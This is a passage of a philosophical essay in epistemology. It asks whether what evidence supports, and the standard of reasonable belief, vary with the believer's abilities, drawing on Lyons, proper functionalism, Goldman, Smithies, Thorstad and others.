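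Lyons adds that nothing in the savants' cases suggests that they have special experiences, whereas we call them savants because they are accurate. The first point is weak evidence that they lack such experiences, because a psychologist timing a savant's answers might well not ask what answering feels like. The reports could therefore leave out vivid experiences of seeing the answer even if savants had them.

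Now suppose that Nora's feeling of certainty is exactly like Cal's, and that neither of them has ever checked an answer. An essentialist who relies on seemings has to say that they are equally justified. This is easier to accept than in the original case, because Cal has no more reason than Nora to think that his feeling is a good guide to the calendar. But it also means that Cal's being right nearly every time adds nothing to his justification until he finds out about it.

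Lyons prefers the *etiological* view, on which *e* is evidence for *h* if the believer gets from *e* to *h* in the right way, for instance by a reliable process. On this view, the calendar rules support "Thursday" for Cal and not for Nora, however the answer feels to them. Lyons suggests that an answer is obvious if it is easy to get reliably right, so what is obvious to one person may not be to another.

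Lyons applies this even to elementary logic. We can validly reason, "If this is a cuckoo's egg, it will hatch first; it is a cuckoo's egg; so it will hatch first." From the same first premise, we can also validly reason, "It didn't hatch first, so it isn't a cuckoo's egg." People find the second form harder, but Lyons says our minds could have worked in a way that made the first form harder.

Suppose two people accept an argument whenever a quick search finds no situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion false. Both accept every valid argument they meet, but the first also accepts 2% of the invalid ones and the second accepts 50%. If half the arguments they meet are valid, about 98% of the arguments the first person accepts are valid, compared with 67% for the second. According to a reliabilist version of the etiological view, the first person is therefore better justified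 than the second in accepting the same valid argument.

When the first person occasionally accepts a fallacy, such as "It hatched first, so it's a cuckoo's egg", this view also implies that the resulting belief is as justified as the others, because it comes from the same reliable process. Lyons accepts this surprising consequence. It seems tolerable for a rare slip, but less so if we say that the premises themselves *support* the conclusion for this person.

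An essentialist can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion, by saying that the evidence supports "Thursday" equally for Cal and Nora (propositional justification) but that only Cal believes it in the right way (doxastic justification). Lyons replies that Cal, unlike Nora, is already justified in believing things about dates he hasn't considered yet. The essentialist could describe this as an ability to form justified beliefs about those dates quickly. If that is all it is, the two sides agree about what Cal can do and disagree about whether to call it a difference in support.

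### Conflicts nobody has noticed

Lyons thinks defeat provides a better argument for contingency. Suppose Rosa and Tom have each heard from a neighbour that Ann got home before three. Both also know that her train left at 2.15 and that the journey takes 50 minutes. Together, these times mean she can't have been home before 3.05, but neither Rosa nor Tom has made the connection. They have better reason to believe the timetable than the neighbour. Rosa would see the conflict immediately if she thought about it, while Tom would have to work it out on paper.

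On Lyons's view, Rosa's belief about when Ann got home is already less justified than Tom's, because, other things being equal, a conflict weakens a belief more if it is easier for the believer to spot. Rosa and Tom have the same evidence, so if Lyons is right, what that evidence supports on balance depends on how good they are at drawing inferences.

The informational view can't explain this difference, because the timetable contradicts the neighbour equally for both. Lyons says this view makes defeat too common and too strong, since an inconsistency that takes years to find would defeat a belief as strongly as an obvious one. The phenomenal view makes defeat too rare, because a conclusion that nobody has drawn doesn't yet seem true to anyone. One could say instead that the conclusion would seem true after some amount of thought, but that amount depends on the thinker's abilities.

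Lyons's example is Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive arithmetic from logic. Frege's Axiom V implied, roughly, that there is a set for every condition. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. Lyons says that Frege had no defeater for the axiom before he read the letter, although other things he believed already implied that it was false. Still believing it afterwards would have been much worse.

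An essentialist can easily explain this, because the letter gave Frege new evidence. A better comparison is between Frege before the letter and someone with the same beliefs who also hadn't noticed the contradiction but would have found it after a minute's thought. If the second person was less justified in believing Axiom V, their different abilities must explain why.

Lyons concedes that differences in how easily people can recall things may be differences in which evidence they possess. He doesn't think differences in inference can be explained the same way, because we don't yet believe all the consequences of our beliefs. Feldman and Conee don't settle the question. They consider someone whose stored beliefs together imply that a conscious belief is false, but are too complex to think about all at once. They mention the option that only conflicts the person has noticed, or could readily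 notice, count as defeaters, which would come close to accepting Lyons's view.

Another option is to count only the evidence Rosa currently has in mind. Her belief would then be as justified as Tom's, and we could criticize her separately for not thinking harder, as Feldman criticizes the professor who didn't look at his newspaper. But this is harder to accept for Rosa than for the professor, because she already has all the information she needs in her head.

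### Creatures designed differently

What the evidence supports could also depend on how a creature's mind is supposed to work. *Proper functionalists* think that a belief's standing depends on whether it comes from faculties that are working properly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes Alvin Plantinga's theory of *warrant*, a word that he, unlike Burge, uses for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. To a first approximation, Plantinga says that a belief has warrant if four conditions hold:

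1. The faculties that produce it are working properly.
2. Those faculties aim at true beliefs.
3. They have a good *design plan*, which means that beliefs formed according to the plan in the right environment are very likely to be true.
4. They are operating in the kind of environment they were designed for.

A design plan specifies how something is supposed to work. For example, a heart is supposed to beat about 70 times a minute. Plantinga thinks God designed our faculties, but other proper functionalists explain design plans by evolution.

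Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, argue that reliability isn't enough for warrant. In their example, Sam has a brain lesion that makes him believe many absurd things, and it also makes him believe that he has a lesion. The process that produces this belief is perfectly reliable, because it occurs only in people with lesions. But Sam has no evidence for the belief, and he doesn't seem to know that it is true.

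Michael Bergmann gave a similar theory of justification in a 2006 book. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Justification Without Awareness* calls the theory a variation on Plantinga's account. On Bergmann's theory, a belief is justified if it meets the first three conditions and the believer doesn't take it to be defeated.

Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* sets out Bergmann's main example. A woman grabs a billiard ball and, because of how it feels, believes that there is a smallish, hard, round object in her hand. For a human, that belief is a fitting response to the feel of the ball, but would not be a fitting response to the smell of a meadow full of flowers. But Bergmann imagines a species whose members have the flowery experience when they grab a billiard ball, and naturally respond by believing that they are holding something small, hard and round. He says that response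 could be fitting for them.

Bergmann relies on the philosopher Thomas Reid's observation that the feeling of touching something hard neither resembles hardness nor logically implies it. If that feeling is no better suited than the smell to indicate hardness, something else must explain why the feeling supports the belief, and Bergmann thinks the design plan does. The expansion defence can't rest on what the creatures have learned, because their responses are unlearned.

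An essentialist can appeal to seemings again. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chris Tucker and Andrew Cullison suggest that different sensations could make the same thing seem true to different species, just as sentences in different languages can express the same proposition. Two species might have different sensations when holding a ball, but it would seem to both that they were holding one, and this seeming would support the same belief for anyone.

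Bergmann answers with the example of a woman with brain damage. When she smells lilac, it seems to her that she is holding a hard ball, and she believes it. Bergmann thinks her belief can still be unjustified because it is the wrong response to the smell. That is plausible if she is an ordinary adult, but then she presumably also knows what balls feel like and notices that she can't feel one. The example would be a better test if she had never touched a ball, but it would then be less clear that her belief was unjustified.

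Tucker also objects that a design plan could include very strange inferences. He imagines someone who believes Gödel's incompleteness theorem solely because his students hate a certain beer. The theorem is necessarily true, so this inference can never lead to a false belief. The encyclopedia suggests that people who accept Reid's point might also accept this inference, because links that seem natural to us might seem bizarre to other creatures. But Bergmann's creatures have the flowery experience when they are holding a ball, so it carries information about whether a ball is there, while the students' taste in beer carries none about the theorem, which would be true whatever they thought of the beer.

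The design plan also differs from the believer's ability. Richard Feldman objected to Plantinga that the twins who saw at once that 111 matches had fallen on the floor knew how many there were, although they weren't designed to know this. Plantinga (1993), in *Why We Need Proper Function*, replies that the twins may not fully understand such numbers, because they seem to lack the concept of multiplication. He also suggests that their design plan could differ slightly from ours. We don't say that Mozart was malfunctioning when he heard a whole piece of music in his head. And if one of the twins started saying "15" when there were 111 matches after having a bad fever, we would say that his ability had been damaged.

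This is a reasonable claim about the twins, but it makes the theory harder to test. If Jeremy got a new design plan on his birthday along with his new ability, he could be justified at once in believing that a hen has 48 speckles, but otherwise he might not be, however reliable he is. Proper functionalists need a way to tell whether he got a new plan without simply relying on whether we already think he is justified.

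### Swampman

The best-known objection to proper functionalism is Ernest Sosa's, which uses Swampman, a chance copy of a man. In Donald Davidson's original story, lightning destroys Davidson himself, and the copy leaves the swamp and behaves just as he would have. Sosa thinks Swampman could have warranted beliefs soon after he forms, if not immediately. But nobody designed Swampman and he has no evolutionary history, so he seems to have no design plan.

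Plantinga doubts that a creature with beliefs could come into existence by chance. As with missing cues, he argues, failing to see an impossibility is a reason to think something possible only if we would have seen the impossibility if it were there. He also argues that if a creature with beliefs can appear by chance, so can one with a design plan. If Swampman had a heart attack from swimming too hard, for example, we would naturally say that his heart had malfunctioned.

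Boyce and Plantinga suggest that if Swampman has no design plan, his true beliefs are true only by accident, as in Gettier's cases, and so aren't knowledge. Their suggestion doesn't help Bergmann much, since people in Gettier cases are normally justified in their beliefs.

Bergmann says that our judgments about whether Swampman's beliefs are justified depend on whether we think of him as functioning properly. He compares Swampman to Swampwoman, who also came into being by chance but has a silicon brain. When she grabs a billiard ball, she has the experience we would have and forms the belief we would form. We are inclined to approve of her response because we judge her by our design plan. But silicon-based creatures with a different plan would judge her by theirs and say that she was malfunctioning.

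Boyce and Moon also defend proper functionalism, but they don't find this convincing. They ask us to imagine Swampman having conversations and writing philosophy papers, while remembering that he has no design plan. He still seems to know things. They think this intuition comes from the principle that, roughly, a belief warranted for one creature is also warranted for any other creature that forms it in the same way in a relevantly similar environment.

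Boyce and Moon reject this principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they draw on research into what people know innately, and argue that some innate responses are appropriate for humans only because of the environments to which humans are adapted. Suppose that human babies naturally assume that hidden objects still exist, and that another species evolved where most things vanish when hidden. A baby of that species has a defect that makes it think like a human baby. If it and a human baby see a toy disappear behind a cloth in an ordinary nursery, both will believe that the toy is still there. Boyce and Moon's argument implies that only the human baby's belief may be warranted.

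It isn't obvious that Boyce and Moon are right. The second baby was lucky to get a way of thinking that works in the nursery, but Swampman was also lucky, and someone who thinks Swampman has knowledge will probably think the baby does too. If Boyce and Moon are right, two creatures with exactly the same abilities can differ in which of their beliefs are warranted. That would be an argument that evidential support is contingent, but not that it depends on the believer's abilities.

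### Minds that are exactly alike

Assuming that Swampman has a mind, he and Davidson are exactly alike mentally. Feldman and Conee hold that for any two possible individuals who are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified to the same degree. Their view therefore implies that Swampman's beliefs are as justified as Davidson's would have been.

Feldman and Conee compare pairs of cases to argue that nothing outside the mind is ever needed to explain why one belief is better justified than another. In one example, Bob and Ray are sitting in an air-conditioned hotel, and both believe it is very warm today because they read yesterday's forecast. Bob's belief becomes better justified when he goes outside and feels the heat. In another, a logic teaching assistant can see at once that some sentences follow from another, while a beginning student has no idea. In a third, Hilary, a brain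 in a vat, falsely believes that he ate oatmeal yesterday, and his belief is better justified if the memory seems vivid than if it seems faint and odd. In each case, a mental difference explains the difference in justification. Feldman and Conee generalize from these cases, though they admit that they have no proof.

These pairs don't test the thesis very well, because the people in them differ mentally. They show that mental differences can affect justification, but not that only mental differences can. A better test would compare two people with identical minds and different surroundings, such as an ordinary person and someone whose experiences all come from a deceiving demon. Many philosophers think the demon's victim is just as justified as the ordinary person, a judgment that supports the thesis.

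Goldman argues that a person's past can matter too. In his example, Ichabod formed a belief on excellent evidence ten years ago and has since forgotten the evidence. Goldman says the belief is still justified, because it was justified when Ichabod formed it and memory has preserved it. On this view, someone with the same mind today who first formed the belief by wishful thinking would be less justified. Feldman and Conee would presumably treat the two alike, as they treated Sally's beliefs about broccoli and peas.

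Even if the thesis is true that the same *mind* justifies the same beliefs, it doesn't imply evidence essentialism, the view that the same *evidence* does. Cal has an ability that Nora lacks, so their minds differ, and the thesis allows his belief to be better justified than hers. Lyons therefore says that his argument is compatible with this kind of internalism. It is incompatible with the kind that requires people to be able to tell by reflection what justifies their beliefs, since they can't always tell how their own minds work.

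Feldman and Conee similarly say in a note that an internalist could explain the teaching assistant's advantage as an inferential skill, which would be a mental difference but not a difference in evidence. They describe this as a non-evidentialist view and don't decide whether it is correct. So someone could agree with them about mental duplicates and with Lyons about Cal, but would have to give up evidentialism.

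Whether Lyons can fully respect the thesis depends on how he measures reliability. In the example about judging arguments, half of the arguments the better reasoner met were valid, and 98% of those the reasoner accepted were valid. If only one in ten of the arguments met had been valid, 85% of those accepted would have been valid, with no change in the reasoner's mind. Lyons acknowledges in a note that the world could affect how reliable some deductive processes are. He could avoid the problem by measuring instead the share of invalid arguments of a given type that a reasoner accepts, which would be 2% in both settings.

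### Combining evidence with reliability

Goldman has proposed that a fully justified belief must both fit the evidence and come from a reliable process. In his example, Shirley and Madeleine have exactly the same evidence about a hypothesis, which supports it to degree 0.45, and both end up 45% confident. Madeleine is very good at judging how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, while Shirley is very bad at it and reaches 45% by a wild guess. Goldman says that their confidence fits the evidence equally well, but that only Madeleine's comes from a reliable process.

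Goldman also argues that reliability alone isn't enough. Sidney believes that it is sunny because this morning's paper forecast sun, and he still believes it while walking through a rainstorm. His experience of the rain defeats his belief, even though he hasn't used that experience to form or revise any belief. Goldman says the natural explanation is that the rain is evidence Sidney has and ignores. If the UV-sighted bird ignores the blank shell, she too ignores evidence she has.

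An essentialist could accept what Goldman says about Shirley and Madeleine, because the evidence supports the same degree of confidence for both. But in a note, Goldman also lets reliability affect what a person would be justified in believing. In his example, Maurice looks at a 12-year-old table. Goldman says Maurice isn't justified in believing that the table is 12 years old, because he has no reliable process for getting from its look to its age. If someone else had such a process, the same look could presumably justify the belief for them.

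Comesaña, in *Whither Evidentialist Reliabilism?*, also combines the two theories, but he ends up closer to essentialism. He considers a proposal that your confidence in a hypothesis should match how often it is true when you have that evidence. Suppose you see the shape of a leaf, and a certain percentage of leaves with that shape come from oaks. You know nothing about oaks, but by luck your confidence that the leaf came from an oak is exactly that percentage. Comesaña says your confidence isn't justified, even if you based it on the leaf's shape, because you haven't learned how the shape is connected to oaks.

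Comesaña concludes that we should measure reliability by *evidential probability*, which is how confident it is rational to be in a hypothesis given certain evidence. These probabilities don't depend on contingent facts about the world. For example, in a world where evolution pushed birds of the same species to have different colours, seeing more black ravens might make it less likely that all ravens are black. He thinks it would still be irrational for someone who didn't know this to become more confident with each black raven that not all ravens are black.

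Reliabilists hoped to explain justification in terms of something else, but Comesaña admits that his theory explains it by a probability that already encodes what is justified. His theory also doesn't answer Lyons's case about the savants. Comesaña agrees that ordinary probability theory wrongly makes everyone certain of every logical truth, but he sets that problem aside. Lyons's case depends on that problem, because Cal and Nora differ in how well they can see what follows from what they know.

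### Could both of them be reasonable?

Some philosophers accept the *uniqueness thesis*, that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to any proposition. *Permissivists* reject it. Lyons notes that most permissivists want to say that evidence can allow a range of degrees of confidence. An essentialist can agree, as long as the range is the same for everyone. Contingency is also compatible with each believer having only one justified attitude, as long as that attitude can differ between believers.

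One objection to permissivism is that if someone's evidence allows both belief and disbelief, it seems arbitrary to choose one and stick to it. Permissivists can reply by appealing to differences in ability. Suppose two doctors read the same file. One is good with statistics, the other at judging how a case looks overall, and each is bad at the other's method. If they reach different diagnoses, neither has chosen arbitrarily, because each would do worse by switching to the other's method.

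The example of the doctors is most convincing if they know what they are good at. But then they have different evidence, and an essentialist can use that difference to explain why both are reasonable. If they don't know what they are good at, they can't cite their abilities as a reason to prefer one method. Each may still be more reliable with their own method than with the other's, so the case depends on the disputed question of whether reliability can justify a belief when the believer doesn't know about it.

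### From calendars to eggs

Lyons limits his argument to memory, intuition and some kinds of inference. Extending it to perception is harder, partly because it is difficult to be sure that two perceivers have the same evidence. One could list what Cal knows about the calendar and check that Nora knows it too, but nobody can describe exactly how a woodpecker looks to an expert.

Goldman uses Irving Biederman's theory of vision to illustrate the problem. According to Biederman, the visual system represents objects as arrangements of simple solid shapes, such as cylinders, and compares these arrangements with models stored in memory. An expert birdwatcher and a novice might represent a bird in the same way, but only the expert has a stored model that matches it. Goldman takes this to show that the expert uses a more reliable process. An essentialist could reply that the model is further evidence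 because it is information about what the bird looks like. By Lyons's own standard, whether the model is evidence depends on whether the expert could base a belief on it. If the model is just part of how the visual system works, she probably couldn't.

Reliability is also a poor measure of perceptual ability. Suppose that, of the two birds whose eggs lie with one end buried in the nest lining, the skilled one accepts 95% of her own eggs and 5% of foreign ones, while the other guesses and accepts half of each. If one egg in ten is foreign, the skilled bird is right about 99% of the time when she believes an egg is hers. The guesser is right 90% of the time, simply because foreign eggs are rare. If half the eggs were foreign, these figures would fall to 95% and 50%. A reliabilist might therefore count the guesser's belief as justified when one egg in ten is foreign, although she can't tell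 the eggs apart at all.

Hit and false-alarm rates describe the birds' abilities better, because they needn't change with the number of foreign eggs. The skilled bird is 19 times as likely to accept her own egg as a foreign one, while the guesser is equally likely to accept either. Someone who accepts the relativity of support could therefore say that the speckles are strong evidence for the skilled bird and no evidence for the guesser. But an essentialist could say that the strong evidence is the skilled bird's *reaction* to the speckles. A biologist who knew the bird's record could use her acceptance of an egg as evidence that it was hers. The bird could do the same only if she were aware of her reaction. If both birds have the same feeling that the egg is theirs, their case is like that of Gus and the other prospector.

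Lyons might not want to say that the speckles support the belief more strongly for the skilled bird, either. Goldman reports that Lyons argued in an earlier book that perceptual beliefs don't need experiences as evidence. One of his examples was blind people who detect walls without any conscious sensation. On that view, the skilled bird's belief could be better justified because her way of recognizing eggs is more reliable, even if the look of the speckles isn't evidence for either bird.

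## Whether the standard of reasonable belief depends on what the believer can do

Suppose the calendar rules support "Thursday" as strongly for Nora as for Cal. Nora still can't see that they do, and it may seem unfair to judge her by a standard she can't meet. The relativity of standards would avoid this unfairness by fitting the standard to the abilities of the believer or of the believer's kind. The UV-blind bird may not need this leniency, though she seems an obvious candidate for it.

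### Beliefs that nobody could form

Feldman and Conee consider an argument against evidentialism that starts from human limits. They put it together from remarks by two other philosophers, neither of whom used it against evidentialism. Hilary Kornblith wrote that "having justified beliefs is simply doing the best one can", given the abilities one starts with. Paul Thagard wrote that principles of inference shouldn't demand more of people than human psychology allows. The argument goes like this:

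1. An attitude to a proposition is justified only if normal human beings are able to have it.
2. Some attitudes that fit a person's evidence are beyond normal human beings.
3. Evidentialism counts those attitudes as justified.
4. So evidentialism is false.

The usual argument for the second premise is that any evidence has infinitely many logical consequences, and nobody can have infinitely many beliefs. Feldman and Conee answer that beliefs in these consequences don't all fit the evidence, because ordinary evidence never makes it evident that all of them follow. And even if more beliefs fitted someone's evidence than she could hold at once, she might be able to hold any one of them, just as someone who can't eat everything on a menu can still eat any dish on it.

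This answer is close to Lyons's view. If a belief fits the evidence only when it is evident to the person that the belief follows, "Thursday" may fit what Cal knows but not what Nora knows, although they know the same rules. To avoid this, Feldman and Conee would have to say that Cal has further evidence, such as the fact that the answer seems to him to follow.

Their more basic reply is that the first premise has no support. If no human could adopt the attitude that best fitted someone's evidence, that attitude would still be the justified one. Some teachers set a standard for an A that most of their students can't reach, and there are standards of artistic excellence that nobody can meet. Similarly, people might be unable to believe what they would be justified in believing.

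The comparison shows that a standard can be out of reach, but not that the standard for reasonable belief is. In ordinary use, "reasonable" is closer to a pass than to an A, and most people would doubt a theory that implied nobody ever passed. Feldman and Conee's theory doesn't imply this, because people can usually form the attitude that fits their evidence. For example, someone who has no idea whether a complicated formula is true can suspend judgment, which may well be the fitting attitude.

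### Missing evidence and mishandled evidence

Lacking evidence is different from being unable to form the belief that fits the evidence one has. The UV-blind bird lacks evidence, but she may still be able to form the fitting belief. If nine in ten eggs are her own and she has good grounds for thinking so, she can be about 0.9 confident that a given egg is hers, which is the attitude that fits her evidence. An evidentialist can therefore approve of her belief without lowering the standard.

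Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, retells a pair of cases from David Christensen that separate ignorance from bad reasoning. Kelly knows that there is a grizzly bear cub close by and that being close to one is dangerous, but it doesn't occur to her that she is in danger. Cherry also knows that being close to a cub is dangerous, but she doesn't know that there is one near Kelly, so she doesn't think Kelly is in danger either. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Similarly, Smithies says that blindness can leave people ignorant of their surroundings without making them any less rational, whereas someone who can't tell whether contradictions are false is less rational.

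Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, treats limits on what a person can infer like limits on what they can perceive. In one example, Morris believes that two things are both true but cannot reliably infer that the first is true, so he suspends judgment about it. Hughes compares him to someone with very bad eyesight who suspends judgment about how many fingers an optician is holding up, and says that both are thinking well given their limitations. Hughes also argues that if we could call Morris irrational, a community of mathematical geniuses could call us irrational whenever we failed to see that a theorem was true.

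The comparison with eyesight doesn't account for the fact that Morris already has the information he needs, while the optician's patient sees only a blur. Suspending judgment therefore fits the patient's evidence but not Morris's. Someone with strict standards could even accept what the geniuses say about us, and hold that our beliefs about difficult theorems fall short of what our evidence supports while the patient's beliefs about the fingers do not.

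### How ideal should the standard be?

In probability theory, every logical truth has a probability of 1. Anyone whose confidence obeyed the theory would therefore be certain of every logical truth, however complicated. Philosophers call this *logical omniscience* and often treat it as a harmless simplification, but Smithies thinks that ideal rationality requires it.

Richard Foley objected that if knowing all of logic is an ideal, so is knowing every fact about the world, and nobody thinks we are irrational for falling short of that. Smithies answers with Christensen's argument that rationality is a matter of reasoning well, and that being more confident that two things are both true than that one of them is true is bad reasoning. Someone who made no mistakes of this sort would be logically omniscient, but might still not know what was in the next room.

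An ideal that requires people to know all of logic conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can", because no human being could meet it. Smithies replies that we already call some people irrational when they can't do any better, such as patients with Capgras delusion who believe that an impostor has replaced their husband or wife. Smithies also distinguishes two senses of "ought". In one, people ought to meet an ideal whether or not they can, just as jugglers, in Feldman's example, ought to keep the balls in the air. In the other, people ought to do only what we could hold them responsible for doing, which depends on their abilities.

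Real people shouldn't always do what an ideally rational person would do, as another of Christensen's examples shows. Someone has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. She knows that she sometimes makes mistakes, so she shouldn't bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. But an ideally rational person would be certain of the theorem and would take the bet. Smithies accepts both judgments. On his view, ordinary standards require one to rule out the options one can't take on the basis of good enough reasoning, then choose the remaining option that ranks highest by the ideal standard.

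This differs from getting as close as possible to the ideal believer's opinions. Smithies imagines someone who is given 50 logical truths and 50 logical falsehoods, all too complicated for him to tell which are which. He should be 50% confident of each, although the ideal believer would be certain which were true. His squared error is 0.25 on every formula. If he guessed instead, giving a probability of 0.9 to the formulas he guessed were true and 0.1 to the rest, he would be right about half the time and his average squared error would be about 0.41. A lucky guesser could do much better, but Smithies would still say he had reasoned badly.

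Lyons objects that we learn nothing about real believers by imagining ideal ones. Physicists can usefully imagine the particles of a gas as perfectly elastic spheres because real particles behave in much the same way, but imagining cows that way wouldn't help anyone study milk production. Physicists who ignore friction also know what they have left out and can add it back later. Lyons says it isn't clear what we leave out when we imagine an ideal believer. He thinks Smithies ends up with two unconnected theories, one about which logical claims are true and the other about how reliably ordinary people form their beliefs.

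Smithies does connect the ordinary standard to the ideal one, since the ordinary standard uses the ideal ranking. But Lyons seems right that the ideal contributes little to the ordinary standard. To decide how confident to be in her proof, the woman in Christensen's example needs to know how often she makes mistakes in proofs like this one, and what an ideal believer would think of the theorem doesn't help her work that out.

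This dispute is about reasoning, so it hardly affects the UV-blind bird. An ideal reasoner with the bird's eyes and memories would know all of logic but still could not tell whether the egg had a mark.

### Standards for limited minds

Other philosophers think that the standard should allow for the believer's limits from the start. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some of them deny that a person's beliefs must all be consistent with one another, because nobody could fully check that they are. Even 100 simple statements can be true or false in about 10³⁰ combinations. A machine that checked a billion billion combinations every second would need about 40,000 years to finish. Other methods are often much faster, but people don't use those on their beliefs either.

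*When Ought Implies Can't* applies a similar idea to psychology. Researchers often explain people's false or inconsistent beliefs by proposing special processes that make people irrational. The paper argues that forming ideally rational beliefs is often too difficult to expect of anyone, so researchers would do better to study the limited methods people use to cope.

Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, compares thinking to physical action. Nobody can require us to lift a five-ton boulder. We could walk from Oxford to London, but that might be irrational when there is a train. Likewise, some calculations are beyond us and others take more time than they are worth. It can then be rational to use a rule of thumb that ignores some of the evidence. Such a rule is sometimes more accurate than a complicated method, because the complicated one can mistake chance patterns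 for real ones. Thorstad is inclined to think that bounded rationality is the only kind, and that we don't need a separate ideal.

Hughes proposes that it is rational to have a belief about something if one can reliably get it right. If one can't, that makes it rational to suspend judgment. This view is lenient about suspending judgment but strict about believing. Suppose that, because of how his brain works, someone can't help giving far too much weight to evidence that confirms what he already thinks. On Hughes's view, the beliefs he forms in this way are still irrational.

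This matters in the wood where foreign eggs are as common as the birds' own and copy the speckles perfectly. The UV-blind bird's belief that an egg is hers is right only half the time there, so Hughes's theory implies that she should suspend judgment. Kornblith's remark about doing the best one can implies the same if she is able to suspend judgment, because then believing isn't the best she can do. So a standard that allows for her eyesight can make this belief reasonable only if she can't help having it, and Hughes would call it irrational even then.

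### Which limits count?

If the standard allows for limits, we need to know which ones. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, points out that we make allowances for poor memory and slow thinking, but not for prejudice, delusions or an inflated opinion of one's own driving. It is hard to explain why, since many of the failings we criticize are as common as the limits we allow for, and people can improve their memory with practice just as they can work on their prejudices. Carr concludes that there is no uniquely correct place to draw the line, so where we draw it depends on convention or context. This is one of Carr's reasons for thinking that only ideal standards are fundamental.

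Carr thinks the ideal standard and the ordinary one are compatible. Suppose Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. Given that it is now 5.40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay a fine. Both statements can be true, because the second takes it as fixed that she will be late. Similarly, people ought never to lose any of their evidence, but given that they have forgotten some, they ought to believe what the rest supports.

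Thorstad answers Carr by distinguishing a person's *cognitive architecture*, which stays the same over time and across tasks, from what is happening within it at a given moment. Working memory capacity is part of the architecture, but the current contents of working memory are not. Thorstad proposes that only the architecture lowers the standard. This sorts Carr's examples fairly well, since people's architecture limits how fast they can think but doesn't force them to overrate their driving.

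It is less clear how Thorstad's proposal applies to a delusion caused by permanent brain damage. The damage seems to be part of the person's architecture, so the proposal might imply that the delusion is rational. Hughes's theory avoids this result because, under it, an inability can make it rational to suspend judgment but not to hold an unreliable belief.

A different problem for Hughes is that what people "can" do depends on what we take as fixed. The philosopher David Lewis said that he could speak Finnish and an ape couldn't, because he had the right kind of larynx and nervous system. But in another sense he couldn't, because he had never learned the language. Hughes's solution is to consider only some of the situations similar to the actual one. A taxi driver on a busy roundabout could easily work out 9 × 12 if he pulled over, but it is fine for him to leave the question open while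 he drives.

Suppose someone else has overwhelming evidence that a friend is a murderer but doesn't believe it because he doesn't want to. Hughes calls this man irrational, but admits not knowing what makes his case different from the taxi driver's. Perhaps the difference is that the driver has a good reason not to think about the question, while the other man has thought about it and ignored his evidence.

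### Whose abilities?

The standard also depends on whose abilities we use. Thorstad and Hughes use the individual's, Thagard's remark was about human beings in general, and Smithies's ideal is a perfect reasoner. Hughes gives a good example against letting the people around us set the standard. Someone with extraordinary eyesight clearly sees a rabbit two miles away. It is surely rational for her to believe it is there, even if everyone she knows doubts that she can see that far.

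Four cases show what difference the choice of standard makes. In each, someone has a false belief and fails to respond to a cue that it is false.

- Colin is colour-blind. He believes that a tomato is ripe because of its size, and he knows that nine in ten tomatoes of that size in his garden are ripe. This one is green, but he can't tell green from red and has nobody to ask.
- Dan is drunk. He picks up a coat and believes that it is his. He can see that it has brass buttons, and he remembers that his own coat has black ones, but he is too drunk to put these facts together.
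- The UV-blind bird belongs to a species that can't see ultraviolet. She believes that an unmarked egg is hers, and has good grounds for thinking that nine in ten eggs are.
- Carla is careless. She has good eyes, but she takes a coat from the peg where she left hers without noticing its buttons, which are in plain view and are the wrong colour.

Let us say that a belief is unreasonable on the individual and species tests if proper use of the relevant abilities would have revealed the mistake. It is unreasonable on the ideal test if a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would not have held it.

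| Believer | Individual's abilities | Species' abilities | Ideal reasoner with the same evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colin (colour-blind) | Reasonable | Unreasonable | Reasonable |
| Dan (drunk) | Depends on whether we use his drunk or sober abilities | Unreasonable | Unreasonable |
| UV-blind bird | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Carla (careless) | Unreasonable | Unreasonable | Reasonable, unless she counts as having seen the buttons |

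The bird's belief is the only one that gets the same result on all three tests. The species test seems too harsh on Colin, whose grounds are as good as hers. Under that test, his belief would become reasonable if everyone else lost their colour vision, even though neither he nor the tomato had changed. We could compare him only with other colour-blind people, but then we would need a reason not to keep narrowing the group until it contained only him.

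Dan's case is a problem for the individual test. If the test uses the abilities he has while drunk, getting drunk can make an otherwise unreasonable belief reasonable. If it uses his sober abilities, his belief is unreasonable. Thorstad would probably say this, since an evening's drinking doesn't change a person's architecture. But anyone who says this has to explain why abilities Dan currently lacks should matter. The ideal test gives a simpler explanation, which is that Dan has evidence that the coat isn't his and his belief doesn't fit it.

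The ideal test is the most lenient with Carla, because a perfect reasoner who hadn't noticed the buttons would also think the coat was probably hers. If Carla's belief is unreasonable, either she has evidence she didn't notice, or evidence can count against a belief even when the believer doesn't have it.

### Evidence one should have had

Kornblith describes a headstrong young physicist who can't stand criticism. After he presents a paper, a senior colleague raises a devastating objection, but the physicist is so obsessed with his own success that he doesn't hear it. Kornblith says the physicist's belief in his theory is now unjustified, although the objection has had no effect on what he thinks.

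Feldman and Conee reply that whether the physicist is still justified depends on what he noticed. If he knows that his colleague is objecting, he has some evidence against his theory and may no longer be justified. If he is too lost in admiration of his own paper to notice any objection, his evidence has not changed, so he is as justified as before. He may lack intellectual integrity, but this is a criticism of his character. They agree that a thorough search for the truth may require gathering evidence responsibly, but they deny that failing to do so always makes a belief unjustified.

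Probability theory gives their reply some support. Suppose Carla is 95% confident that the coat is hers, and that looking at the buttons would settle the question. There is then a 95% chance that looking would make her certain it was hers, and a 5% chance that it would make her certain it wasn't. On average, her confidence after looking would be 95%, the same as it is now. So the fact that she hasn't looked is no reason for her to be less confident. But if she had avoided looking because something made her suspicious, that thing might itself be evidence.

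Carla may still have had a good practical reason to look. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, Thorstad argues in his book *Inquiry Under Bounds* that inquiry is best understood as a matter of practical decisions. On this view, her mistake might just be that she didn't take a second to check, when leaving with someone else's coat would inconvenience both her and its owner.

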